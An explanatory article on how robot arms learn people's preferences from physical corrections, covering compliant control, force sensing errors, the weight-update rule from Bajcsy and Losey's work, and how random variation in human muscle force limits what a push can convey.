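# How Reliably Physical Corrections Tell a Learning Robot What People Want

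## Physical corrections and how a robot senses them

A physical correction is a push, pull or twist by which a person changes what a moving robot is doing. Such corrections are studied in physical human–robot interaction, the field concerned with robots that share a workspace with people and touch them, by design or by accident. Engineers in this field have traditionally treated a push as a disturbance, to which the robot should give way safely before returning to its original motion. A newer line of research also treats the push as evidence of what the person wants. Someone who pushes a robot probably dislikes something it is doing, and the direction of the push hints at what.

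The usual example comes from *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017). A robot arm moving a person's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table carries it so high that it would break if it slipped, so the person presses the end of the arm down. If the arm only gives way, it rises again as soon as the person lets go, and they have to keep pressing until the task is over. If it learns from the push, it keeps the mug low for the rest of the trip. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives a harder example. A person who only wants to lower the cup also tilts it by pushing down, and in a simulated version they tend to pull it towards their own body as well.

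### Corrections and other kinds of feedback

In a full demonstration, a person guides a passive arm through the whole task by hand, and every moment reflects their choice of path, however clumsily they carry it out. A correction shows only what should change during a short stretch of a motion the robot planned, and the software has to work out what that change implies for the rest of the path. The person making a correction also has to push against a moving arm, so some of the force goes into overcoming the arm's motion and resistance.

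People can also give feedback without touching the robot, by watching two motions and saying which they prefer. Such a ranking avoids muscle errors but carries little detail. A preference for the second motion doesn't show whether the cup's height or its tilt made it better, or how much further the motion should change. A push has a direction and a size, so it can carry more information than a ranking, but also more error.

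An accidental bump doesn't reflect a preference, but it can produce the same force reading as a deliberate push. The robot therefore needs evidence beyond the size of the force to tell them apart.

### How the arm gives way

What a push does to the arm depends on the controller, the program that sets the motor commands many times a second. Under impedance control the arm yields like a spring and damper around its planned path. Along one direction the rule is

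$$m\,\ddot{e} + b\,\dot{e} + k\,e = F$$

where $F$ is the interaction force, the force between hand and robot, and $e$ is the distance between the arm and its planned position. One dot marks the rate at which that distance changes and two dots its acceleration. The designer chooses the mass $m$, the damping $b$ and the stiffness $k$. For their experiments Losey and colleagues used a simpler version that sets only the damping and the stiffness and leaves the arm its natural inertia.

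If the person pushes steadily, the arm eventually stops moving relative to its path, so the first two terms become zero and $e = F/k$. A push of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water, then moves an arm with a stiffness of 300 N/m by 10/300 of a metre, or 3.3 cm. With a stiffness of 1500 N/m, the same push moves it 0.7 cm. Both are ordinary settings. Franka Robotics' *Datasheet Franka Research 3* (2026) gives an adjustable range of 10 to 3000 N/m for an arm common in research laboratories.

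Short pushes behave differently because the arm needs time to settle. The figures below use the equation with a steady 10 N push, a mass of 2 kg and just enough damping to prevent overshoot.

| Stiffness | Displacement after 0.1 s | Displacement once settled | Time to come within 2% of settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 N/m | 1.2 cm | 3.3 cm | about 0.5 s |
| 1500 N/m | 0.5 cm | 0.7 cm | about 0.2 s |

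After a tenth of a second, the soft arm has moved a little over twice as far as the stiff one, although it will end up moving five times as far. Displacement alone is therefore a poor measure of how hard someone pushed. Nor does force alone show how far someone wants to move the cup, because the force needed depends on the controller's stiffness setting. A person who wants the cup 3.3 cm lower, and who watches it while pressing, needs 10 N on the soft arm and 50 N on the stiff one.

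The spring model also explains how a downward push can tilt the cup. Suppose the hand presses with 10 N at a point 5 cm to the side of the axis about which the gripper can turn. The push then also exerts a torque of 0.5 newton-metres (Nm). If the controller holds the gripper's orientation with a rotational stiffness of 10 Nm per radian, well inside the range that Franka Robotics lists, the cup settles about 3 degrees off level. At 2 Nm per radian, it settles about 14 degrees off. An off-centre grip is enough to tilt the cup, even if the person has a steady hand and doesn't intend a tilt.

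Admittance control works the other way round. A sensor measures the applied force, the controller calculates how a chosen virtual mass would move under that force, and the motors make the arm move accordingly. In its simplest form the rule is

$$m_v\,\dot{v} + b_v\,v = F$$

where $v$ is the arm's velocity, $m_v$ the virtual mass and $b_v$ the virtual damping. Under a steady push the arm approaches a constant speed of $F/b_v$. With a damping of 80 N·s/m, one of the values that Keemink, van der Kooij and Stienen (2018), in *Admittance control for physical human–robot interaction*, use to illustrate the method, a 10 N push leads to 12.5 cm per second. How far the cup travels then depends on how long the person pushes as well as how hard, and after the push the arm slows to a halt and stays where it is.

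This version has no spring. *Towards Collaborative Drilling with a Cobot Using Admittance Controller* (2020) explains that a spring stores energy and pulls the arm back to its starting point, which is a nuisance when a person is steering by hand. *Compliance while resisting* (2025) notes that designers add a spring term when the arm has a position of its own to return to, but leaves it out for hand-steering. The coffee-carrying arm has its own planned path, so it needs a spring or some other pull towards that path. Otherwise it would stay wherever the person left it.

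The choice between the two methods depends largely on the hardware. Impedance control suits light arms with little friction and can work without a force sensor. Admittance control suits heavy, high-friction machines that a person could hardly move unaided, because the motors move them. *Learning Physical Interaction* (Shan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 53 robot-learning systems that use touch or force and found that impedance control was the most common compliant method.

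Losey and colleagues deliberately kept some resistance in their learning robot. They could have saved computing time by replanning from wherever the person had moved the arm, but then the arm would never push back, and the person could not feel where it was heading or judge whether it needed another correction. However, the resistance also makes the force harder to interpret.

### Measuring the push

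Robots obtain the interaction force in three main ways: from torque sensors in the joints, from a force sensor at the wrist, or by inferring it from the arm's motion and motor currents. All three measurements include effects other than the person's push.

A joint torque sensor usually sits between a joint's gearbox and the next link of the arm. It contains an elastic part that twists slightly under load, and strain gauges turn the twist into an electrical signal. Such sensors respond to contact anywhere along the arm that loads the joint, which is useful when a person grabs the forearm instead of the gripper. Their raw readings, however, also include the torque needed to hold the arm up and move it. Software has to subtract that part:

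$$\tau_{\text{ext}} = \tau_{\text{measured}} - \tau_{\text{free}}$$

Here $\tau_{\text{free}}$ is a model's estimate of the torque that the same motion would require if nobody touched the arm. Any error in that estimate stays in the result and looks like contact.

*FACTR 2* (2026), a study of force sensing on cheap arms, measured how much error remains in estimates of external torque. In one test, a Franka arm moved for five minutes with nobody touching it, so the true external torque was zero. The arm's built-in torque sensing was off by 0.45 Nm on average across the joints. A disturbance observer, a standard method that uses a model of the arm instead of torque sensors, was off by 2.4 Nm. A 10 N push acting half a metre from a joint's axis produces 5 Nm there, so the built-in error is about a tenth of that signal and the observer's is about half.

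The same study shows that better modelling can replace much of the hardware. A neural network trained on about ten minutes of contact-free motion reduced the error to 0.41 Nm, slightly below that of the built-in sensing. When a person pushed on the arm, the network's estimate differed from the built-in one by 0.55 Nm on average. The experimenters had no independent record of the true force, so this second figure measures how closely the two estimates agree, not how accurate either one is.

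Joint torques also leave it unclear where the person pushed. At a single joint, 10 N applied half a metre away and 20 N applied a quarter of a metre away give the same reading. Readings from several joints narrow the possibilities, but the software still has to solve for the force and its location at once. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) makes the problem manageable by assuming a pure push on the robot's surface, with no twist or pull. That is reasonable for a collision, but a person correcting a cup-carrying arm can grip the arm and pull or twist it, so the assumption would leave out part of what the sensors ought to detect.

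When the person holds the gripper, a robot with a wrist sensor does not have to work out where the force is applied. The sensor sits between the arm and the gripper and measures force along three directions and torque about three axes. Its reading barely changes if the person pushes on the arm's side of the sensor, such as on the forearm. Undetected contact can also make a robot push back, which is worse than missing the correction. In *UKF-Based Sensor Fusion for Joint-Torque Sensorless Humanoid Robots* (2024), an operator pushed a humanoid's leg above its force sensors, which could not register the contact. A conventional torque estimate was then so far off that the controller drove the joint against the push.

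The wrist sensor also measures the inertia of anything mounted beyond it. If a gripper and cup with a combined mass of 2 kg accelerate at 1 m/s², they add 2 N to the reading even when nobody is touching the robot. Keemink and colleagues describe a case where an admittance controller is set to make a 10 kg robot feel like 2 kg, with another 2 kg beyond the sensor. Basic admittance control cannot compensate for that extra mass, so the person feels about 4 kg in slow movements. Force sensors also drift over time and with temperature, and uncorrected drift looks like a faint, constant push.

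Arms without force sensors have to estimate force from motion and motor current. Under impedance control, the force is the settled displacement multiplied by the stiffness. Before the arm has settled, this estimate is too low. A tenth of a second into the 10 N push, it would be about 3.5 N for the soft arm in the table. Motor current gives a faster signal, but friction in the gears distorts it. Shan and Pham (2023), in *Sensorless Estimation of Contact Using Deep-Learning for Human-Robot Interaction*, identify friction hysteresis as the neglected difficulty. The friction in a joint depends on how the joint has just been moving, so the same current can correspond to different outside forces, especially as the arm stops and starts. Converting current to torque also requires a constant that usually comes from the manufacturer. If that constant is 10 percent too high, every torque calculated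 from it will also be 10 percent too high.

The coffee's weight can cause errors in all of these methods. If the controller's model includes the empty cup but not 0.3 kg of coffee, the missing weight appears as a steady downward force of about 3 N. On the 300 N/m arm, this force makes the cup sag by about 1 cm. A person gently pushing the cup down to show that it should be lower would produce much the same force and sag.

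### Features and preference weights

To learn from the push, the robot needs a list of features the person might care about, which its designers supply. A feature is a measurable aspect of the robot's motion, such as the cup's height above the table, its tilt, its distance from the person or the length of the path. Each feature has a preference weight, a number that represents how much the person cares about it. A path's score is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight, and the robot plans the path with the highest score.

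Suppose an arm can carry a cup along two paths, each scored from 0 to 1 for height and length. The high path scores 0.8 for height and 0.2 for length, and the low path scores 0.3 and 0.4. If the weights are −0.2 for height and −1 for length, the totals are −0.36 for the high path and −0.46 for the low one, so the arm takes the high path. If the weight on height becomes −1, the totals become −1.0 and −0.7, and the arm takes the low path. In this scheme, the robot learns from a correction by adjusting the weights after a push.

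Storing weights instead of the corrected path lets the robot apply a correction in other situations. In an example from Losey and colleagues, a person pushes a robot closer to one table, and the robot then also moves closer to a second table without being touched there. The robot can apply a mistaken lesson in the same way. If the push on the coffee cup also tilted it, and the tilt changed the weight on keeping the cup level, the arm may keep tilting the cup after the person lets go. This is unintended learning, meaning a change in the preference weights caused by a part of the push the person did not intend.

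The list of features also limits what the robot can learn from a correction. Bajcsy and colleagues and Losey and colleagues both assume that the robot already has the relevant features. If a person lowers the cup because it blocks their view of a screen, but no feature describes the view, the push can only change the weights on listed features such as height and tilt.

The force that a robot works with is thus a sum of three parts:

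$$F_{\text{measured}} = F_{\text{meant}} + F_{\text{unmeant}} + F_{\text{sensor error}}$$

Better sensors and better models of the arm shrink the last part but not the second, which is a real force from the person's hand that even a perfect sensor would record. If the person presses the coffee cup down and the cup also tilts and drifts towards them, the measured force doesn't show which parts of the push they meant.

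## How a robot turns a push into an estimate of preferences

Bajcsy and colleagues introduced the basic method for learning preference weights from physical corrections, and Losey and colleagues later derived it in more detail. The robot starts with a guess at the weights and plans a path. When a person pushes, the software works out a path they might have wanted instead, compares the features of the two paths, shifts the weights towards the second path and plans again. It repeats this at every time step while the push lasts. Bajcsy and colleagues reduced the update rule to a single line of arithmetic by making several simplifications, some of which discard information about how the person pushed.

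### A model of why people push

The method starts from a score for each moment of the task:

$$r = \theta \cdot \phi - \lambda \lVert u_h \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ lists the feature values at that moment, $\theta$ is the set of preference weights, and $u_h$ is the person's push. The constant $\lambda$, the effort cost, sets how much a person's dislike of exertion counts against getting the robot's behaviour right. The first term is the weighted sum of features described earlier, and the second subtracts points for the person's exertion. A robot with the right weights would get a high score without anyone pushing it.

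The robot knows its own position and speed but not the weights $\theta$. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting when part of the situation is hidden. Each push gives the robot evidence about the weights.

To use the clue, the robot needs to know how likely a person with given weights would be to push in a given way. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that better corrections are exponentially more likely:

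$$P(u_h \mid \theta) \propto e^{Q(u_h;\,\theta)}$$

The value $Q$ is the total score that would follow from the push if the robot behaved ideally afterwards. Suppose a person who wants the cup low can press down, do nothing or lift, with values of 2, 1 and 0. The model gives these actions probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. For a person who doesn't care about height, all three actions have the same value, so each has a probability of about 33%. Pressing down is about twice as likely from the first person as from the second. If the robot starts with a probability of 50% for each kind of person, a downward push raises the probability that the person wants the cup low to about 67%.

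This model allows for mistakes, since it gives even the worst push some probability. However, the probability of a mistake depends only on how badly the push serves the person's aims. The model has no term for muscles that waver more under heavy load, or for an arm that pulls to one side every time.

### From a force to an intended trajectory

Calculating $Q$ exactly is too slow for a moving arm. The hidden-state problem has two dimensions for every joint, one for position and one for speed, plus one for every feature, so a seven-joint arm with three features has 17 dimensions. Losey and colleagues note that solvers could not find exact answers within a second even for a toy problem with four dimensions.

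The method simplifies the problem in three ways. First, the robot plans as if it were about to learn the true weights, so it never moves just to test what the person wants. Second, it keeps a single best estimate of the weights instead of assigning probabilities to a range of possible weights, so it cannot distinguish a weight based on ten clear pushes from one based on a single accidental push. Third, it compares whole paths instead of momentary forces.

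For that comparison the robot needs an intended trajectory, the path it supposes the person wanted. It gets one by bending its own plan:

$$\xi_h = \xi_r + \mu A^{-1} U_h$$

The robot's planned path is $\xi_r$ and the intended trajectory is $\xi_h$. $U_h$ contains the push at the current moment and zeros at all others. The number $\mu$ sets how far a given force bends the path, and the matrix $A$ spreads the bend to neighbouring points. Without this spreading, the intended trajectory would differ from the planned path at only one point.

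Losey and O'Malley (2017) introduced the bending step in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* so that people could change where a robot was going next as well as where it was. In their version, a force bends a stretch of the future path, which then rejoins the original. They assume the plan's overall timing is correct, so a push can change the speed locally but can't make the whole task take longer. A person who holds the arm back because it is moving too fast can't express that through this step.

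The shape of the bend depends on $A$. In the journal version, $A$ links each point to its immediate neighbors. For a path of ten equal steps with fixed ends, the bend is tent-shaped. If a push at the midpoint lowers the path there by 5 cm, the points one step away drop by 4 cm, those two steps away by 3 cm, and so on to zero at the ends. The same force applied two steps from the start lowers the path there by only 3.2 cm, and the total drop over all the points is 64% as large. How much the robot learns from a push can therefore depend on when the person pushes, even if they press equally hard and want the same thing.

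Losey and O'Malley's robot followed the path as bent by the person's push. Bajcsy and colleagues' robot used the bent path as evidence about the weights and then planned a new path. In simulations by Losey and colleagues, a robot carried coffee over a laptop that a simulated person wanted it to avoid. The robot that only bent its path made local changes that added up slowly. The robot that learned weights followed the preferred path after four corrections, and the simulated person needed less effort.

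In another simulation, the simplifications only slightly increased regret, the shortfall from the best possible score. The simulation was small enough to run a slower method that kept probabilities for the possible weights. On a normalised scale, Losey and colleagues measured regret of 0.55 for the slower method and 0.62 for the fast one. The simulated person pushed just as the exponential model predicts, so the result shows the effect of the simplifications only for a person who fits the model.

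### The update rule

The robot now has two paths to compare. For each feature it calculates a feature count $\Phi$, the sum of the feature's values along the path. The probability of the intended trajectory is then approximately

$$P(\xi_h \mid \xi_r, \theta) \approx e^{\,\theta \cdot [\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)] \;-\; \lambda \lVert \xi_h - \xi_r \rVert^2}$$

An exact version would divide by a total over every path the person could have wanted. Bajcsy and colleagues replace that total with a quantity based only on the robot's own path. They also assume the true weights probably lie near the initial guess $\hat\theta^0$, and a constant $\alpha$ sets how far away they might be.

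For one feature and one correction, the best estimate is the $\theta$ that maximises

$$\theta\,\Delta\Phi - \frac{(\theta - \hat\theta^0)^2}{2\alpha}$$

where $\Delta\Phi$ is the difference between the two feature counts. The effort term has gone because it doesn't contain $\theta$ and so can't affect which value is best. Setting the slope to zero gives $\theta = \hat\theta^0 + \alpha\,\Delta\Phi$. The same steps for many features and repeated corrections give the rule

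$$\text{new weights} = \text{old weights} + \alpha \times \text{change in feature counts}$$

The constant $\alpha$ thus becomes the learning rate. Similar rules already existed for learning from corrected paths and full demonstrations. Bajcsy and colleagues derived the same update from an explicit model of people's pushes and applied it during the task.

Suppose someone pushes the coffee cup towards the table and accidentally tilts it. The robot scores how close the cup is to the table and how much it is tilted, and the robot's learning rate is 0.5.

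| Feature | Robot's path | Intended trajectory | Change | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the table | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.4 | +0.20 |
| Cup tilt | 0.0 | 0.1 | +0.1 | +0.05 |

The person wanted the first change, but the second is unintended learning. If the weight on tilt started at zero, it is now 0.05, and the robot scores a slightly tilted cup better than a level one. The rule doesn't distinguish between the two changes. The tilt has a smaller effect only because it was a smaller part of the bend, and an accident that changed a feature by 0.4 would have counted as much as the deliberate push.

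### The first user study

Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a JACO2, a seven-joint arm made by Kinova. In each of three tasks, the arm carried a cup but began with a fault, either letting the cup tilt, carrying it too high or taking it over a laptop. Participants corrected both a robot that learned from their pushes and one that used only impedance control. They tried each task twice with each robot, making 120 attempts, 60 of them with the learning robot.

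With the learning robot, people used less force and spent less time touching the arm. The task cost, which measured how far the motion departed from the desired one, was also lower. All three differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0001). Participants also rated the two robots on seven-point scales, with higher scores being better.

| Survey measure | Impedance control only | Learning |
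|---|---|---|
| The robot understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Correcting it took little effort | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| The robot worked with me | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Its response was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

Learning did not make the robot more predictable. One participant said that after a hard enough push the robot would sometimes "fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly. A learning arm may change its whole remaining path after a push, while an arm that always springs back is at least consistent. People who can't anticipate the change may also struggle to judge how much more to push.

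The experimenters chose the "true" preference in each task. They showed participants the robot's original path and the desired one, and asked them to make the robot follow the desired one with as little intervention as possible. This gave the study a clear standard for success, but it also gave participants a definite target, which someone at home with a vague sense that the cup is too high may not have.

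The study also tested the problem in the worked example under easy conditions. Each task had two features, the robot's velocity and the feature that needed correcting, and a single unknown weight described the preference. When the cup was too high, the robot had no weight for tilt that an accidental twist could change. The task cost also counted only the feature that needed correcting. The results are good evidence that learning from pushes works better than ignoring them, but they show little about how well the rule works when a push changes several features at once.

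### What the rule assumes about the hand

**A harder push changes the weights more.** Doubling the force bends the path twice as far, which roughly doubles the change in the weights when the bend is small. The robot therefore treats a firm push as a strong preference, even if the person pushed hard only because they are strong or the arm is stiff. The stiff arm described earlier needs five times as much force as the soft one for the same displacement, so the same correction changes its weights about five times as much unless the designer reduces $\mu$ to compensate.

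*Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) also points out that errors in the size of a correction matter more as the robot improves. Suppose the cup is 4 cm too high, and that being too low is as bad as being too high by the same amount. Lowering it by anything less than 8 cm is an improvement. Once it is only 1 cm too high, the correction must be less than 2 cm. A person who overshoots and leaves the cup 3 cm too low has therefore improved the first position but would have worsened the second. Jin and colleagues propose using only the direction of a correction, which must point towards a better motion but can have any size. They also criticise the use of an intended trajectory, because the bending step can add features that the person never expressed.

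**The robot treats every change as intended.** All the features that differ between the original and corrected paths contribute to the update. Because the arm's motion links these features, a push meant to change one often changes others. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) gives the example of a person who drags a robot's arm away from a laptop. The drag also moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these changes could explain the correction.

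Accidental changes can cancel over many pushes if the feature has a direction, such as distance to the left or right, and the errors fall evenly on both sides. But if the tilt feature measures how far the cup is from level, wobbles to the left and right both increase it. If the cup starts level, a hand that wavers equally in both directions would still keep teaching the robot to tilt it. Losey and colleagues recognise the broader problem and propose a version that updates only one feature at a time.

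**The rule treats each time step as independent evidence.** It adds up the updates from every step, so if the robot updates ten times during a push, an off-centre grip that tilts the cup throughout can count ten times, although the person made only one mistake.

Separate pushes can depend on each other too. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, asked nine people to redirect two robot arms carrying a grocery bag. They had to change where the bag went without stretching or squeezing it, but could move only one arm at a time. The first push therefore distorted the bag a little, and the next restored its shape. A robot that interpreted each push separately inferred from the first that the bag's shape didn't matter.

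Li and colleagues had the robot choose among three possible sets of weights. When it treated corrections as independent, it chose correctly 31% of the time, about the same as guessing. It was correct 53% of the time when it used only the final path, and 82% when it used the whole sequence of corrections. The study was small, and its task made the corrections unusually dependent on each other, so the gap would probably be narrower for a single arm carrying a cup. Still, the study shows that sensible corrections can mislead a robot that interprets each one separately.

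The original score includes a penalty for effort, but the approximation drops it from the final rule, so effort doesn't affect how the robot interprets a push. Suppose each centimetre of lowering a cup is worth $w$ to a person, and the effort of lowering it by $d$ centimetres subtracts $\lambda d^2$. Their best choice is $d = w/(2\lambda)$, so a robot that knew $\lambda$ would infer $w = 2\lambda d$. If tiredness doubles $\lambda$, the person lowers the cup half as far while caring just as much. A robot using the simplified rule would take the smaller correction as evidence of a weaker preference.

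Li and colleagues keep effort in the calculation. For each possible set of weights, they work out the best result a person could have achieved, counting the effort of all the pushes, and compare the actual corrections with it. They have to do most of this calculation before the task starts because it is too slow to do during a push.

The simplified rule also changes the weights only when someone pushes, so the robot learns nothing when a person watches it and leaves it alone. Later researchers, however, have tested whether the timing of an intervention is informative.

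### Developments up to 2026

Recent methods still learn from people moving the arm, but several rely less on the exact push. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assumes only that a corrected motion is better than the one it replaced, not that it is close to the best possible. The method also compares moments before the person stepped in, on the hypothesis that the person saw the motion as getting steadily worse.

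Wang tested this on 876 recorded corrections from a study with 120 participants and found that the form of the score mattered a great deal. The task was to infer where the person wanted an object to go, with zero error for a perfect match. When the method compared the corrected and original motions point by point, a weighted sum of features had an error of 1.57, while a neural network that could combine the features in more complicated ways had an error of 0.07. The features described things such as progress towards the goal, so the result doesn't show that a weighted sum would do as badly with cup height and tilt. Wang also hasn't yet used the learned scores to control a robot. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026), a related paper on the same group of participants, uses the moment of intervention as evidence about the goal.

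Other researchers train the robot's policy, the program that turns sensor readings into movements, instead of using preference weights. In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) let people gently nudge a compliant arm while it keeps working. The robot learns small adjustments to its existing policy from these nudges and from force readings. This improved success rates by more than 50% on two tasks, flipping a book and fitting a belt.

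*When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) describes a method that relies even less on the details of each correction. People's corrections determine the directions in which the robot may adjust its movements and the rough size of the adjustments. The robot then finds the adjustment by trial and error, using a reward for completing the task, and never copies the person's movements. An accidental twist can still widen the range of movements the robot tries, but it doesn't become a target. The method works only if the robot can measure whether the task succeeded. A cup that arrives safely earns the same reward whether it travelled high or low, so the robot can't learn from that reward which height the person preferred.

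Some methods are designed to get clearer evidence from people. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot says which feature it is unsure about before it requests a demonstration. Ngui and colleagues keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person move objects in a virtual scene instead. If the person moves only a laptop, the arm's posture and path length stay the same, so neither can explain the change. Ngui and colleagues made the test examples themselves and have not yet studied how other people would use the system.

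## Random variation in the force people apply

The learning rule described above takes the size of a push as a sign of how much the person cares. But nobody can repeat a force exactly, and stronger forces vary more. Physiologists call this signal-dependent noise, meaning random variation in muscle output that grows with the size of the output. In its simplest form,

$$\text{SD} = c \times F$$

where $F$ is the average force and SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the force spreads around that average. The constant $c$ is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. If $c$ is 0.05, a person trying to hold 10 N produces a force with an SD of 0.5 N, so about 95% of readings fall between 9 and 11 N. At 40 N the SD is 2 N, and the same range runs from 36 to 44 N.

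This noise may also shape how people move. In 1998 Harris and Wolpert proposed that the brain plans a movement to minimize variation in its end point. Very fast movements need strong commands to the muscles, and strong commands are noisy, so a smooth rise and fall in speed gives better accuracy. *Sources of Signal-Dependent Noise During Isometric Force Production* (Jones, Hamilton and Wolpert, 2002) reports that the theory accurately predicts the paths of arm movements and the trade-off between speed and accuracy if $c$ is constant. By the same reasoning, a quick shove on a robot arm should be less accurate than a slower, gentler push.

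### Why stronger forces vary more

Jones and colleagues tested whether the noise arises in the muscle or earlier, in the nerve signals that control it. Five people pressed a thumb against a fixed force sensor to match targets on a display, set between about 20% and 70% of their maximum force. After three seconds the display went blank, and they tried to keep their effort constant for another four seconds. The researchers removed slow drift from the recordings and measured the remaining variation.

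They fitted the relation $\text{SD} \propto F^{p}$, in which $p = 1$ means that the SD doubles when the force doubles. The average $p$ was 1.05, which is close to simple proportionality, but individual values ranged from 0.62 to 1.86. Doubling the force would therefore multiply the SD by about 1.5 for the participant with the lowest $p$ and by about 3.6 for the participant with the highest.

The researchers then made the same muscle contract by electrically stimulating its nerve fibres. The force still varied a little, but the variation no longer grew with the force, so contraction alone couldn't explain the earlier growth.

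To look for the cause, Jones and colleagues simulated a muscle with 120 motor units. A motor unit is one nerve cell and the muscle fibres it controls, which twitch each time the cell fires. The nervous system normally activates small units first and adds larger ones as the force rises. Because the largest units in the model twitched 100 times as strongly as the smallest, irregular firing made the total force vary more at high forces. The value of $p$ was 0.88 when units were added in order of size and 0.51 when they were added in random order, as happens under electrical stimulation.

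### How large the variation is

The coefficient of variation is lower for force than for the nerve and muscle activity that produces it. Hasson, Gelina and Woo (2016), in *Neural Control Adaptation to Motor Noise Manipulation*, give typical values of less than 0.06 for steady force and 0.1 to 0.3 for the firing of motor nerve cells. In their own recordings of electrical activity in the upper-arm muscles, it was about 0.2. Force is probably steadier because a muscle responds too slowly to follow every rapid change in its input.

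Stronger muscles also tend to be steadier. In *The scaling of motor noise with muscle strength and motor unit number*, Hamilton, Jones and Wolpert (2004) tested four joints in six people. In one participant, $c$ was 0.033 at the thumb, 0.022 at the index finger, 0.013 at the wrist and 0.005 at the elbow. Their simulations suggest that stronger muscles are steadier because they have more motor units, whose errors partly cancel. Four times as many units would roughly halve $c$. A push from the elbow should therefore be steadier than a press of the thumb, although they strapped the arm down and tested each joint alone.

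Sharing a load can help in the same way. Todorov, in *Cosine Tuning Minimizes Motor Errors*, predicted that the error in the total force would shrink when several muscles pull in the same direction, and confirmed this in an experiment. If a person with a $c$ of 0.05 pushes with 20 N using one hand, the SD is 1 N. If two hands supply 10 N each and their errors are independent, the SD of the total is $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}$, or about 0.7 N.

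Even for a single muscle, $c$ isn't constant. In *Control of motor output during steady submaximal contractions is modulated by contraction history*, Darendeli and Enoka (2024) asked 37 people to hold a steady force by pulling one foot upwards against a fixed device. The participants then raised the force by another 20% of their maximum, returned to the original level and held it again. The table gives the coefficient of variation as a percentage.

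| Steady force, as share of maximum | Before the stronger effort | After it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 2.8% |
| 70% | 2.9% | 3.9% |

Light forces varied most in proportion to their size, and every force became less steady after the stronger effort. Many participants also found it hard to return to the lower force, and in one trial the force stayed above the target for about three seconds. Darendeli and Enoka think that some motor units recruited for the stronger effort kept firing afterwards. If arm muscles behave similarly, a gentle correction will be less reliable after a firm one than after rest.

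### The dispute over the source

In *Noise in the nervous system*, Faisal, Selen and Wolpert distinguish noise, which is random and not part of a signal, from variability, which is any difference between repeated responses. Nagamori, Laine and colleagues (2021) argue in *Force variability is mostly not motor noise* that researchers have confused the two. They attribute only a small part of the variation in force to irregular firing and separate muscle twitches.

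Nagamori and colleagues simulated the main muscle that lifts the foot, with 200 motor units. They included two effects missing from the model that Jones and colleagues used: separate twitches merge into a smoother pull as nerve cells fire faster, and the tendon absorbs rapid fluctuations by stretching. With both effects included, the simulated muscle's force varied much less than a real muscle's, and the variation did not grow in proportion to force. Removing the tendon, halving the number of motor units or changing how units joined in did not restore the proportional growth.

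Nagamori and colleagues suggest that most of the variation comes from how people control force. A person sees or feels that the force is wrong and adjusts it, but the adjustment arrives late, so the force rises and falls about once or twice a second. Because the adjustment reaches many motor units at once, their errors don't cancel out. They also point to experiments in which people's force dropped by up to 20% of their maximum when they could no longer see it, while the faster variation stayed the same size. If that variation depended only on the force, it should have shrunk as the force dropped.

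The simulation is good evidence against the older explanation but weaker evidence for the new one, because it did not include the delayed adjustments that are supposed to cause the variation. It also does not contradict the thumb measurements, since the dispute is about why force varies, not whether it does. Darendeli and Enoka describe a position between the two explanations. Earlier work suggests that irregular firing matters most at low forces and slow, shared changes in firing matter most at higher forces, though the two overlap.

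The source of the noise affects how a robot should allow for it. If the muscles cause most of it, a designer could measure $c$ once for each person. If control causes most of it, $c$ will also depend on what the person can see and how attentive they are. *Performing Isometric Force Control in Combination with a Cognitive Task* gives some support to the second explanation. A simultaneous mental task made force more variable at 50% of maximum but not at 10%, although the difference between the two levels was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

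### Why more readings don't remove the error

The largest fluctuations in force are slow. Novak (2016) reports them at 0 to 4 cycles per second, with a separate tremor at 8 to 12. A fluctuation of one cycle per second can keep the force above its intended level for half a second, which may be as long as the whole push. All readings taken during that time will be too high.

Suppose a person tries to push with 10 N for half a second, the force varies with an SD of 0.5 N, and the robot takes 100 readings a second. If the errors in the 50 readings were independent, they would mostly cancel, and the average would have an SD of $0.5/\sqrt{50}$, or about 0.07 N. But if the correlation between two readings $t$ seconds apart is $e^{-t/0.16}$, which puts half of the variation below one cycle per second, the average has an SD of about 0.33 N. Averaging the 50 readings then reduces the error only slightly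 more than averaging two independent ones would. Taking 1,000 readings a second would barely lower the SD of the average.

A slow error therefore counts again at every update, like the off-centre grip described earlier. In this example, the error in the total is about 3% of the intended change, so a push that should have raised a weight by 0.20 would typically raise it by between 0.193 and 0.207. That is a small error for one feature. The problem is bigger for a robot that also tracks its own uncertainty. If it treats the readings as independent, it will overestimate the precision of its estimate by a factor of nearly five.

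### How many levels of force a robot could tell apart

The noise also limits how finely a person could grade their pushes. Take an ideal case in which $c$ is 0.05 at every force, the sensor is perfect and the person can choose any force between 2 and 40 N. If neighbouring levels are two SDs apart, each is 10% higher than the one below. The number that fit is

$$\frac{\ln(40/2)}{\ln(1.1)} \approx 31$$

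A choice among 31 levels carries roughly 5 bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. This count is generous, because with levels so close together, a robot that picks the nearest one would be wrong about a third of the time. Spacing the levels four standard deviations apart cuts the error rate to about 5% but leaves only about 16 levels.

| Coefficient of variation | Levels two SDs apart | Levels four SDs apart |
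|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 76 | 39 |
| 0.05 | 31 | 16 |
| 0.10 | 16 | 9 |
| 0.20 | 9 | 5 |

Doubling the noise roughly halves the number of levels, which costs about one bit.

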